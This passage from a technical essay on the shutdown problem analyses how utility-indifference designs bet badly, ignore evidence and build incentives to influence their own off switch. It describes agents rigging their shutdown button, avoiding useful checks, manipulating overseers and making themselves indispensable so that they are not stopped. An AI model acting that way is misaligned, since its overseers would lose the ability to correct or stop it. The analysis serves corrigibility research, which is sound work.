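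Many ordinary contracts contain a bet on the agent's own off switch, though few people will offer that bet directly. The agent takes the button bet if it earns an extra 1 for promising delivery on Friday, owes 1,000 if it misses the date, and could be late only because of a shutdown. It would also sell insurance against its own shutdown for almost nothing, and would pay nothing to buy any.

None of this gives the agent a reason to touch the button. But by accepting these contracts, the agent fails the requirement that it otherwise maximize U_N, because a U_N maximizer with the same world model would reject them. Soares and colleagues therefore claim that their agent meets this requirement only under "an appropriate interpretation" of it. The better goal described under *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* is an agent that responds to signs of an approaching shutdown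 and limits the damage without trying to influence the button.

### Bets on facts the overseers notice

The next offer doesn't mention the button. A buyer offers the agent 10 for a ticket that requires the agent to pay 100 if the plan has a fault. The true chance of a fault is 0.30, so the sale is worth 10 − 30 = −20. An agent with the conditional design acts as if the chance were 0.043, which makes the expected payout 4.3 and the sale worth +5.7, so it sells. Agents with the causal and random-event designs use 0.30 and refuse.

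The −20 is the sum of contributions from unpressed and pressed cases. In unpressed cases, the agent does make 5.7 on average, which contributes 0.695 × 5.7, or about +4. In pressed cases, the chance of a fault is 0.885, so the average result is 10 − 88.5 = −78.5, which contributes about −24. An auditor who looked only at agents that nobody had shut down would see a profit and miss the net losses, which all fall on the overseers of agents that have been shut down.

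Testers can detect the causal design with a different ticket. Suppose the ticket costs 20, pays 100 if there is a fault, and is fully refunded if the overseers press the button. Because of the refund, the ticket affects the agent's payoff only when the button is unpressed, and in those cases the true chance of a fault is 0.043. The ticket's true expected value is therefore 0.695 × (4.3 − 20), or about −10.9. The causal design acts as if an unpressed button were no evidence about faults, so it expects a payout of 30 and no refund. It values the purchase at +10 and buys. The conditional design uses the correct probability for unpressed cases and declines.

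A ticket on the link between the overseers and the button is even more harmful. It costs 20 and pays 100 if the overseers push the button and the button stays up. This never happens in the world model, so the ticket is worth −20. Under the causal design, this outcome has a probability of 0.305, so buying the ticket has an expected value of +10.5.

The table gives the value that each design places on each offer. An agent accepts when the value is positive.

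| Offer | True value | Conditional | Causal | Random-event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1 if unpressed, lose 1,000 if pressed | −304.3 | +1 | +1 | −304.3 |
| Win 1 if nobody tries to press, lose 1,000 if someone does | −304.3 | +1 | −304.3 | −304.3 |
| Win 1 if no shutdown takes effect, lose 1,000 if one does | −301.3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sell for 10 a ticket paying 100 on a fault | −20 | +5.7 | −20 | −20 |
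| Buy for 20 a ticket paying 100 on a fault, with a refund after a press | −10.9 | −15.7 | +10 | −10.9 |
| Buy for 20 a ticket paying 100 if the overseers push and the button stays up | −20 | −20 | +10.5 | −20 |

The causal design would pass a test that used only the fault ticket, and the random-event design would pass a test that used only the button bet.

### Bets the agent can arrange

So far, the agent has only accepted or refused bets that others offered. It can do more harm when it can choose what triggers the button press.

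Soares and colleagues give the standard example. Under U_N, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the coin, or it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, an unpressed button is no evidence about the coin, so E[U_N | unpressed] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | unpressed] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

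Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used against evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the action one would most like to learn one had taken. Building the arm violates the requirement that the agent not cause the button to be pressed. If the arm already exists and presses the button on *heads*, the agent has a reason to remove it, which would violate the requirement that the agent not prevent a press.

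The agent doesn't need to be able to reach its button in either case. It could commit itself to doing damage whenever it is disappointed, so that the overseers press it in exactly those cases. If the overseers tend to shut the agent down after something it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change the overseers.

The agent may accept a bet on an arbitrarily unlikely outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in ten million chance of winning 1,000,000, so its true expected value is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. An agent with the conditional design can buy the ticket and build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. An unpressed button then implies a win, so the plan is worth 999,999 to the agent. In reality, the ticket will almost certainly lose and the device will press the button.

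The causal design doesn't build the device, because its as-if chance of winning stays at one in ten million and the plan is worth −0.9 less the cost of the device. The random-event design doesn't build it either, because a failed signal after a press is no evidence about the lottery. But if the agent can tamper with the signal, it can ensure that the button is pressed and rig the wiring so that the signal gets through unless the ticket wins. A failed signal then implies a win, so the agent again values the plan at 999,999.

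An agent with fixed weights gains less from this trick. Arbital notes that if the agent commits to pressing the button whenever its ticket loses, it acts as if it had a 75 percent chance of winning, which is the weight it gives to an unpressed button. In the asteroid example, if a strike has a utility of −100 under both utility functions, expected utility is −99 if the agent leaves the button alone and −25 if it makes the commitment. The agent would therefore give up as much as 74 units of utility to get control of the button.

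After making the commitment, the agent also stops caring how likely the asteroid is to strike, as long as the chance is above zero. It acts as if the probability were 25 percent whatever the true chance, so it would see no value in a rocket that halved the true chance. The agent also breaks both demands about the button, because a commitment to press *if and only if* the asteroid strikes requires it to press after a strike and to stop the overseers from pressing after a miss.

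If its signal is tamper-proof, the random-event design can't manage the news in this way. But its mistaken odds on the signal can still give it a reason to press its own button. Suppose it has assets of 1,000 and proposes a bet to a businessperson. The bet is void unless the button goes down. If the signal then works, the agent hands over the 1,000, and if the signal fails, the businessperson pays 10,000. Once the bet is live, its true value to the agent is

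0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −890

The businessperson therefore expects to gain 890 and agrees. The agent acts as if the signal always fails after a press, so it values a live bet at 10,000. If it leaves the button to the overseers, the bet goes live with probability 0.305 and is worth 3,050 to the agent, compared with 10,000 if it has the button pressed. The agent counts no loss from the press itself, because it also plans as if the shutdown won't take effect. So it has its own button pressed, and 99 times in 100 it loses everything and shuts down. This violates the requirement that the agent not cause a press, even though nobody can influence the random event.

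A more reliable signal makes the bet worse for the agent and more attractive to the businessperson. An agent with Armstrong's own version of the design would bet on the wiring even with nobody near the button, so it would lose its money without a press.

### Coherent probabilities and sure losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose it money whatever happens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. They will buy a one-dollar wager on each for a total of $1.02, but exactly one wager will pay out, so they lose two cents either way. Philosophers use such examples to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains that the argument rests on two theorems: the Dutch book theorem, that anyone whose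 betting prices break those laws is open to a sure loss, and its converse, that anyone whose prices obey them is not.

For a fixed action, the agent is not open to a Dutch book, even though it bets badly and its prices are inconsistent with its world model. The conditional design's as-if weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the agent's prices are consistent with one another and, by the converse theorem, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The same is true of the other two designs.

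Coherence does little to protect the agent from bad bets. The agent accepts the button bet even though the bet's expected value is −304.3 by its own forecast. If someone offers the same bet on ten unrelated plans, the agent wins 10 in total if all ten buttons stay unpressed, which has a probability of about 2.6 percent, and otherwise loses at least 991. The other side isn't guaranteed a profit but is very likely to make one.

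The agent is also vulnerable to something slightly weaker than a Dutch book. If the conditional design is offered a ticket that costs exactly 1 and pays 1 if the button stays unpressed, it acts as if the ticket were certain to pay, so it has no objection to buying. The ticket can never make a profit, and it loses the whole price 30.5 percent of the time. The agent has this weakness because it treats a button press, which can happen, as having zero probability.

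A bookmaker can also spread the bets over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes three wagers, the last made later than the others, that together lose the bettor two cents in every case. This doesn't work against the conditional design, because the agent keeps its pre-review probabilities if the overseers don't press. To guarantee a loss, the bets would have to lose money in every case where the overseers don't press, and no set of bets the agent accepts at prices based on those probabilities can do that.

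For the causal design, the answer depends on what it does after the review. Suppose it goes back to ordinary conditioning once it sees the button. A bookmaker can then proceed as follows:

1. Before the review, sell the agent a fault ticket for 25. The agent values the ticket at 30.
2. Also before the review, have it accept the button bet, to win 1 if unpressed and lose 1,000 if pressed.
3. If the button stays unpressed, buy the ticket back for 5. The agent now puts the chance of a fault at 0.043 and values the ticket at only 4.3.

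If the overseers don't press the button, the agent loses 25 − 5 − 1 = 19. If they do, it has paid 25 and lost 1,000, and the ticket can return at most 100. The agent loses either way, provided it judges each offer separately. The mechanism with the hidden die avoids this sure loss because its agent still cares only about cases in which a device moved the button. That agent learns nothing about its plan from the overseers' decision, so seeing an unpressed button never changes its as-if probability of a fault.

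The converse theorem also protects the conditional design only while its action stays fixed, since each action brings its own as-if distribution. Suppose that building the arm in the coin example lowers U_N by 1. The agent then gets 9 on heads and −1 on tails with the arm, and 10 on heads and 0 on tails without it. The arm leaves it worse off however the coin lands, yet the agent compares 9 with 5 and builds it. It would do so even if the arm lowered U_N by any amount up to 5. The agent can incur this sure loss without a bookmaker, as long as it can tie the button to the coin.

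### Two subagents that bet against each other

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, use such extreme odds. They divide the agent into two subagents. The first maximizes E[U_N | do(unpressed)] and acts as if the button were certain to stay unpressed. The second maximizes E[U_S | do(pressed)] and acts as if the button were certain to be pressed. Either subagent can veto any action, in which case the agent takes some default action instead. The subagents can also negotiate and make binding contracts.

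Wentworth and Lorell argue that the subagents will bet all their influence against each other on whether the button will be pressed. Suppose that full control of the second action is worth 10 to either subagent, and that sharing control is worth 5. The first subagent offers to give up all control if the button is pressed in return for full control if it is not. Since it acts as if there will be no press, it counts this trade as a gain from 5 to 10. The second acts as if there will be a press, so it also counts the trade as a gain of 5. Once the overseers have decided whether to press the button, one subagent has full control, and the whole agent follows U_N if the button is up and U_S if it is down, as the designers wanted.

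The deal depends on the false odds. If the second subagent used the true probability of a press, it would expect 0.305 × 10 = 3.05 from the deal and would prefer to share. Both parties to this bad bet are parts of the same machine, so nobody outside it loses anything.

The veto gives this design an advantage over the compensation term. In the first step, the agent can only take actions that are at least as good as the default action by both standards. The first subagent can't build helpers that ignore the button, because they would do badly under U_S and the second subagent would veto them. The second subagent would also veto the bet that loses 1,000 after a press, if U_S counts the loss.

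Wentworth and Lorell are least sure of their claim that the agent won't manipulate the button. They argue that both subagents act as if nothing in the world affects the button. One reader objected with a case of three equally likely scenarios. The overseers press the button in the first and don't in the second, and both scenarios are worth 0 to both subagents. In the third, the AI gets control of the button, which is worth 6 to the first subagent and −6 to the second. If the AI presses in the third scenario, the first subagent expects 0 given an unpressed button, and the second expects −3 given a pressed one. If it doesn't press, they expect 3 and 0, so both would agree not to press. The calculation is correct for subagents that condition on the button, but the proposal has them intervene on it, so the choice in the third scenario changes nothing for either. The reader accepted this. Wentworth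 and Lorell worry that bets with outsiders who hold ordinary beliefs might bring back the incentive to manipulate the button.

Outsiders can take the agent's money because, as another reader pointed out, it will bet heavily that the button is independent of the human who presses it. In the running example, suppose a ticket costs 20 and pays 100 if the overseers push the button and it stays up, or if they don't push and it goes down. The true chance of either is zero, so the agent would lose the 20. But the first subagent puts the chance of a payout at 0.305. The second acts as if the button goes down regardless, so it puts the chance at 0.695, the probability that nobody pushes. Their expected payouts are 30.5 and 69.5, both above the price, so neither vetoes the purchase.

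Replies to Wentworth and Lorell argued that some inefficiency may be acceptable in an agent that tolerates correction. They also suggested adding a third subagent that uses the true world model and cares only about making money on the agent's internal bets. This subagent would correct the prices, but nobody in the discussion could say whether it would also give the agent a reason to influence the button. It might well, since a subagent that has bet on the button has a stake in whether it is pressed.

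The replies raise several other objections:

- **Lost capability.** One reader argued that a solution shouldn't make the agent worse at its work, and that taking bad bets on false beliefs does.
- **Investment.** Suppose an action costs 1 now and yields 10 in every later period. The second subagent acts as if the shutdown comes first, so it sees only the cost and uses its veto. The answer was that this depends on U_S, which may not count the 1 at all.
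- **Bargaining.** Either subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share. A default of doing nothing makes matters worse, since a subagent that wants shutdown may be content with it.
- **Repeated rounds.** If the overseers have many chances to press, the subagents may stake everything on the first. They could agree to build a successor that follows U_N for ever if the button stays up in round one, and then later presses would do nothing. Wentworth and Lorell's extension has a separate subagent for each time at which a press could come, which means more vetoes.

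The as-if probability of a press for the agent as a whole depends mostly on the subagents' relative bargaining power and has little to do with any forecast. Suppose U_N and U_S count money equally and the first subagent has nine times the weight of the second. The agent will then accept a bet that gains 1 if the button isn't pressed and loses up to 9 if it is, as if the chance of a press were 10 percent. This holds only if the bet leaves the second subagent no worse off than the default action would. A designer who wanted the agent to bet sensibly on the button would have to set the bargaining weights to match the true probability of a press, and reset them whenever it changed.

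### The conflict between indifference and sane bets

All of these agents take some bet on the button, or on something connected with it, that they ought to refuse. Audere proves that this is no accident. The proof concerns an agent that should pursue a utility function U while being indifferent to some event, such as a press, and it uses two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
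- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected U than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

The second condition is meant to describe an agent that won't give anything up to change the event's probability. Both conditions sound mild. Audere's example is a war between Northland and Southland, in which the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who usually persuades the country he visits to surrender. He charges a fee of 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

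| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, the two possible bets leave Northland's chances the same, so the sane-bets condition applies and the agent must prefer to bet on Southland. But a Southland bet is worth 0.1 more if the courier carries it to Southland, whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer sending it there. If the courier goes to Southland, a bet on Northland has the higher expected value, so the agent must prefer that bet. But a Northland bet is worth 0.1 more if the courier carries it to Northland, whoever wins, so the agent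 must prefer to send it there. No agent can satisfy both conditions here without circular preferences, and Audere shows how to construct a similar case for any U that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

In the shutdown problem, a Northland victory corresponds to the button not being pressed. The conditional design uses only the column for a Northland victory, where the highest number is 1.0. It therefore sends the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland, which is truly worth 0.1, even though two other options are worth 0.8. The design fails to bet sensibly, although its single score for each action prevents circular preferences and it satisfies weak indifference.

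Thornley proves a related result from different conditions. He shows that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming requirements will often try to prevent or cause a press, even when this means giving up something else they value. His theorems assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Audere's proof doesn't need that assumption, because its two conditions directly imply all four preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this result only by violating one of the conditions for some pair of actions.

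One of the assumptions has to be dropped, and the one that rules out circular preferences is a poor choice. An agent with circular preferences may pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the option it started with. The other assumptions are more open to question.

#### Giving up sane pure bets

A reader replying to Audere suggested that when two actions make a press of the shutdown button equally likely, the agent should compare them only by how well they do if nobody presses it. This removes the circularity. The reader also thought it was closer to what designers want, since an agent with a shutdown button shouldn't plan for its own success after a press. Audere answered that such an agent will risk a million dollars to win one cent by betting that nobody will press the button. The reader has a point about plans for after a press, but the agent would be betting the overseers' money,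 which they will still want after the agent is shut down.

Another reader objected that the sane-bets condition can require an agent to manipulate its overseers. Suppose an AI is meant to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence at once and also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. Both plans make a press very unlikely, and the virus scores higher under U_N, so the condition requires the agent to prefer the virus. The condition depends only on the probability of a press, whether that probability is low because the overseers are content or because the agent has tampered with them. It covers much more than bets, and a designer could reasonably limit it to actions that leave the overseers alone.

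#### Giving up weak indifference

Some readers doubted that indifference to shutdown was worth having. One noted that a shutdown can be evidence of low utility, and another wanted an agent that prefers to shut down when its users want it to.

The condition can also require the agent to give up value to make a press more likely. Suppose three outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely, and the overseers press only after the worst. The average is 7.5 without a press and 0 with one. By giving up 1 in every case, the agent can get them to press after the middle outcome too. The averages rise to 9 and 1.5, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer this, although it is 1 worse off in every case. Here as elsewhere, conditional expectations let the agent raise its averages by changing what a press indicates about the outcome, without improving any outcome. Restating the condition with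 interventions removes this fault, but the proof still applies to the agent. In the war example, U depends only on the agent's choice and the winner, so setting the winner from outside gives the same numbers as learning who won.

Audere also uses a simpler condition: the agent is indifferent between two actions if they do equally well when the switch is pressed and equally well when it isn't. Together with sane bets, this condition implies weak indifference. The argument assumes there is a third action with the payoffs of one of the two actions and the press probability of the other. A reader asked how to construct such an action and got no answer. The doubt affects only this implication, since the proof about the war doesn't use it.

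#### Limiting the agent's options

The proof concerns an agent that satisfies both conditions in every possible situation. In a particular job, the four options may never arise together, and an agent that isn't allowed to bet on its button won't lose money that way. Audere replies to this kind of suggestion that the disposition remains, and that the agent will act on it when it meets the wrong offer. Banning wagers would not be enough, because deadlines and insurance can involve the same bet. A cap on what the agent can lose through any one contract would be easier to enforce. With a cap of 50, its expected loss on the button bet would be 0.305 × 50 − 0.695, or about 14.6.

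One reader proposed tossing a coin between the two options worth 0.8, which would give the agent an expected utility of 0.8 and each country an even chance of winning. That is a sensible choice in this war, but the two conditions still rank the four unmixed options in a circle. The coin toss also works only because the two options are worth the same. If one were worth slightly more, the agent would have to give up some expected utility to stay neutral. Audere recommends looking for agents that break one or both conditions in clear and limited ways, so that designers know in advance how much the agents can lose on bad bets.

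## Testing what information the agent will pay for

An agent also reveals its as-if probabilities by what it will pay to learn. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning a fact before it chooses. An agent that acts as if an event can't happen places no value on evidence about that event, so it will turn down reports that an ordinary maximizer would buy and ignore them even when they are free.

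### Why free evidence can't hurt an ordinary maximizer

Suppose an agent can either choose an action now or look at some evidence first. If it chooses now, it expects the highest E[U; a] among its actions. If it looks first, it can choose the best action for each possible result e, so it expects

Σ P(e) × (the highest E[U | e; a] among its actions)

where Σ means a sum over the possible results. For any one action, E[U; a] is the average of E[U | e; a] over those results. Looking first replaces every term in the average with the best one available for that result, so the total can't fall. It rises only if some result would lead the agent to a better action than the one it would have taken anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on this in a proof about their wristband robot, and give the intuition that an agent can always close its eyes to what it has learned.

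The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends it to agents that are unsure exactly what they have learned.

Without restrictions, the claim that free evidence never hurts is "clearly false", according to Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the conditions it needs:

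- The evidence costs nothing.
- The agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the facts its success depends on.
- The agent will later use the evidence in the way it would now want to.
- The agent's probabilities add up to 1, even over infinitely many possibilities.

They also credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing that learning can do harm when other people react to it. Overseers with a shutdown button react to the agent's learning.

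Suppose an agent gives some event Z a probability of zero. After any evidence e that it thinks possible, its probability of Z is P(Z and e) / P(e). P(Z and e) can't exceed P(Z), so the result is still zero. If the evidence bears only on Z, the agent does the same thing whatever the evidence is, so the value of the information is zero.

### Foresight of a shutdown

An agent has to choose between two projects. The long one delivers 10 units of work, or nothing if the overseers shut the agent down first. The short one delivers 8 either way, because the agent finishes it before any shutdown. The chance of a shutdown is 0.305, whichever project the agent picks.

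| | No shutdown (0.695) | Shutdown (0.305) | Expected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long project | 10 | 0 | 6.95 |
| Short project | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Choosing with perfect foresight | 10 | 8 | 9.39 |

The short project is the better choice by the designers' measure, which counts work delivered. By the same measure, knowing in advance whether a shutdown is coming is worth 9.39 − 8 = 1.39.

Agents with the conditional or causal design score both projects by how they turn out when the button isn't pressed, so they value the long one at 10 and the short one at 8. The random-event design gives the same scores because it acts as if every press fails, and a failed press doesn't interrupt the work. All three agents pick the long project, which delivers 1.05 less on average than the short one. They place no value on a forecast of whether they will be shut down, because in every case their planning counts,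 the forecast would be "no shutdown" and they would still pick the long project.

Indifferent agents don't use a free forecast either. Suppose an alarm goes off before 90 percent of shutdowns, and also 10 percent of the time when no shutdown is coming. After an alarm, the chance of a shutdown is about 80 percent and the long project is worth only about 2. An ordinary maximizer would keep to the short project after an alarm and switch to the long one otherwise, which makes the alarm worth about 1 to it. The indifferent agent would correctly forecast an 80 percent chance of a shutdown and then start the long project. If the alarm were perfect, the conditional design would have no score for either project after an alarm, because the probability of the button staying unpressed would be zero.

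The same reasoning applies to anything that is useful only if a shutdown comes. The agent won't write handover notes, keep a fallback plan or deliver work in stages if it has to give up anything it values to do so. It doesn't care when the overseers meet or what would make them stop a project, unless those facts are relevant to something else it wants.

Safe stopping points are a more serious case. Suppose an agent on a building site could give up 1 unit of utility to arrange its work so that it can stop halfway without dropping anything, and that an unprepared stop does 50 units of damage. The arrangement is actually worth 0.305 × 50 = 15.25, but the agent won't make it. U_S rewards a safe stop, but under the conditional design, the penalty in the compensation term cancels the gain from preparing for one. After a press, the agent will stop as safely as it still can, but it may already be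 holding a girder that it can't safely put down.

Carey and Everitt note that indifferent agents don't prepare for a shutdown instruction. Their proof that such an agent will stop safely therefore has to assume that the agent's first action always leaves it able to obey. They also assume that stopping the agent never has negative expected value for people, whatever it has done. On the building site, the second assumption fails because the agent had no reason to make it true.

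### Tests of the agent's own plan

In the running example, the agent's plan has a 30 percent chance of a fault. Suppose a fault does 100 of damage whether or not the overseers later press the button. The agent can pay 10 to run a test that finds any fault in time to fix it at no further cost.

The test costs 10 and prevents an expected 30 of damage, so it is worth buying. Agents with the causal and random-event designs use the true chance of a fault, value the test at 30 and buy it. An agent with the conditional design acts as if the chance were 0.043, so it values the test at 4.3 and declines. Declining saves it 10 but leads to an expected 30 of damage that the test would have prevented.

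Cases in which the overseers notice the fault and press the button account for 27 of that 30, and the conditional design leaves those cases out. If the overseers caught 99 percent of faults, the agent would value the test at only about 0.45. The true value would still be 30, because in this example pressing the button doesn't undo the damage.

If a press prevents the damage, the test prevents only about 3 of damage, close to the conditional design's estimate of 4.3. The causal and random-event designs still value the test at 30, because they act as if no shutdown will take effect in time, so they spend 10 on a test worth 3. This errs on the side of safety and loses less than skipping a test worth 30. The test would also cut the chance of a press from 30.5 to 5 percent, but none of the three designs includes the work this would save in its estimate.

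#### An early look at the overseers' verdict

The overseers' decision is evidence about the plan. Suppose they have reached a final verdict but haven't acted on it yet, and the agent could look at it before deciding whether to run the test. If they have decided to press, the chance of a fault is 0.885 and the test is worth buying. If they have decided not to, the chance is 0.043 and the test isn't worth its price. An agent that tested only in the first case would expect to lose 0.305 × 10 = 3.05 on tests and 3 on undetected faults, or 6.05 in total. Always buying the test costs 10, so looking at the verdict first is worth 3.95.

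The look is also worth 3.95 to agents with the causal and random-event designs. They are indifferent to the coming shutdown, but not to what the overseers have seen in the plan. The look is worth zero to an agent with the conditional design, because it already acts as if the verdict is favourable.

#### Paying to avoid free evidence

The conditional design can make an agent pay to avoid useful information. Suppose the agent can run a free check that finds and fixes half of all faults, but the overseers relax when they see it checking its work and catch only 60 percent of the remaining faults instead of 90 percent. The check lowers the chance of a fault from 0.30 to 0.15, which reduces expected damage by 15. But the probability of a fault that the overseers miss is now 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06, and the probability of an unpressed button is 0.06 + 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8675. The as-if probability of a fault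 therefore rises from 0.043 to 0.06 / 0.8675, or about 0.069, so the agent would pay up to 2.6 to avoid the check.

This is consistent with Good's result, because running the check changes how the overseers behave and so makes an unpressed button weaker evidence that the plan is sound. If the check had no effect on the overseers, an agent with the conditional design would accept it.

The table compares what each piece of information is worth to the agent, before subtracting any price, with its true value. In the last three rows, a fault causes damage whether or not the overseers press the off switch.

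| Information | True value | Conditional | Causal | Random-event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight of a shutdown, before choosing a project | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test that finds any fault | 30 | 4.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Early look at the overseers' verdict | 3.95 | 0 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Free check that makes the overseers relax | 15 | −2.6 | 15 | 15 |

An agent with the causal design can have its own reason to avoid evidence if it goes back to ordinary conditioning once it sees the button. Suppose it can run the fault test only after the review. Before the review, it values the test at 30, but it knows that once it sees an unpressed button, it will put the chance of a fault at 0.043 and refuse to pay 10 for the test. It would therefore give up to 20 to avoid seeing its own button, which is an alarming preference in an agent that is meant to obey that button. The version with the hidden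 die avoids this problem for the same reason that it avoids the bookmaker's sure loss.

### Reading the incentives off a diagram

Designers often don't have numbers like these. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find some of the same incentives from a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility, and one for every other variable that matters. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes the variable before it chooses.

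A variable X has value of information if the agent can reach a higher expected utility with an arrow from X to the decision than without one. For the two projects, the best expected utility is 9.39 with the arrow and 8 without it. The decision must not affect X, or the agent would have to observe a result of its choice before making it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows whether X *could* be worth knowing. We add the arrow from X to the decision, treat the decision and everything else the agent observes as known, and look for an open path from X to a utility node that the decision can affect. The path can run along arrows in either direction. These rules determine whether it is open:

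- A known variable closes a path that runs through it in a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C).
- Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is closed unless B, or something further down the arrows from B, is known.

X has no value without an open path, whatever the numbers are, but if there is one, some choice of numbers gives X a positive value. In the paper's example, a model predicts the grades of university applicants. An applicant's race affects which school they attended, and the school affects their grades. Race has no value for the prediction if the school is already an input to the model, but it may have value if the school isn't.

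Our diagram has nodes for the choice, the fault, the button and the utility. An arrow runs from the fault to the button, because the overseers look for faults, and another runs from the fault to the utility, because faults do damage. The button and the choice each have an arrow to the utility as well. We assume for now that the choice doesn't affect the button.

For an ordinary maximizer, the button has an arrow directly to the utility, so knowing the button's state in advance may be valuable. The causal design scores every action with the button held at "unpressed", which removes that arrow. The only open path left runs from the button back to the fault and then to the utility. An early look at the overseers' verdict is worth 3.95 because of this path. If the agent has already run the fault test, the fault is known, which closes the path and makes the look worth nothing. The conditional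 design treats the button's state as already known, so observing it adds nothing.

#### The incentive to control the button

Everitt and colleagues also ask when an agent has a reason to influence a variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) quotes a definition of an older concept, the value of control, as the most a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to set a variable as well as possible. In the project example, a wizard who kept the button up would let an ordinary maximizer earn 10 from the long project instead of 8 from the short one, so control is worth 2. Few agents can set any variable they like, so the 2021 paper defines an instrumental control incentive, which requires that the agent's own decision can affect its utility by changing the variable. A diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when its arrows form a path from the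 decision through X to the utility.

If the choice can affect the button, an ordinary maximizer has a path from its choice through the button to its utility. This path can be cut at either arrow. Cutting the arrow from the choice to the button means building a button that the agent can't influence, and an ordinary maximizer could then safely take an interest in its own shutdown. But that arrow is hard to cut when overseers respond to what the agent does. The causal design cuts the arrow from the button to the utility. This removes the incentive to control the button, but it also removes the agent's reason to value foresight of a shutdown, which is worth 1.39 in the project example. Arrangements for stopping safely also lose their arrow to the utility, since they matter only after a press.

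Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar cut for a system that recommends posts and could get more clicks by making its users' opinions more extreme. They would reward the system for the clicks a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions, so changing those opinions would not increase its reward.

Carey and Everitt use one diagram for both kinds of indifference, in which the reward depends on an imagined instruction that the agent can't influence. The diagram is accurate for the causal design, but for the conditional design it is accurate only when the button and the utility have no common cause. When they share a cause, such as the fault, arrows from the choice and the fault meet at the button, and treating the button as known opens a path between them. The choice then affects what an unpressed button indicates about the fault. This is why the agent avoids the free check,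 and why the agent in the last section builds an arm to press its own button when a coin lands tails.

These criteria are useful for finding incentives that a designer has overlooked, but Everitt and colleagues warn that they don't measure how strong an incentive is. In the fault test, for example, testing lets the agent's choice affect the fault, and the fault affects the utility, so the diagram allows for an incentive to control the fault under both the conditional and causal designs. It doesn't show that the conditional design would give up 4.3 units of utility for the test, while the causal design would give up 30.

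After the first step, the agent does need to respond to the button. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive and mention shutdown buttons as a case where designers may want one. The compensation term preserves this incentive, so the agent has to watch the button when it is time to obey it, even though it had no use an hour earlier for a forecast of whether the button would be pressed.

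### Which losses the designers asked for

A designer can answer that indifference was meant to produce an agent with no interest in its own shutdown. The goals Armstrong and O'Rourke list for these methods include making an agent act as if an event could never happen and making it switch between reward functions as if it hadn't anticipated the change. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds agents on this principle. The agent models a world that deliberately differs from the real one, finds the best action in that world, and takes the same action in the real one. Holtman uses the method to design an emergency stop button.

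Holtman also distinguishes a model used as a theory from a model used as a specification. Suppose that in a model of a dice game, the score is the sum of two dice, and a player throws two ones but records 12. If the model is a theory, it is wrong, but if it is a specification, the player has broken the rules. On this view, an as-if probability of zero is part of the agent's specification, so the fact that overseers do press buttons is no objection to it.

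This is a good defence of the agent's choice of the long project. To learn when its overseers would stop it, an agent would have to study them, and what it learned could also help it influence them. The overseers know their own plans better than the agent does, and can assign it the short project when they expect to stop it. Losing 1.05 units of work, or the 1.39 that foresight is worth, seems acceptable.

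The defence doesn't cover the fault test. The designers asked the agent not to care about the button, but they didn't ask it to act as if its plans were sound. The causal design is just as indifferent to shutdown, and it still buys the test. So the expected 20 that the conditional design loses by declining the test is a side effect of conditioning that indifference doesn't require.

Safe stopping points are the hardest case for the defence, because an agent built to the causal design neglects them too. The designers wanted an agent that plans as if no shutdown were coming, but they also wanted to be able to press the button without causing too much harm. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since even an attentive overseer has no reason to stop it if stopping does more harm than letting it carry on. An indifferent agent can end up in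 the same position by not preparing for a stop. If an unprepared stop does 50 units of damage and the rest of a bad plan would do 40, sensible overseers will let the agent finish.

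## Testing whether the agent warns its overseers and keeps the button working

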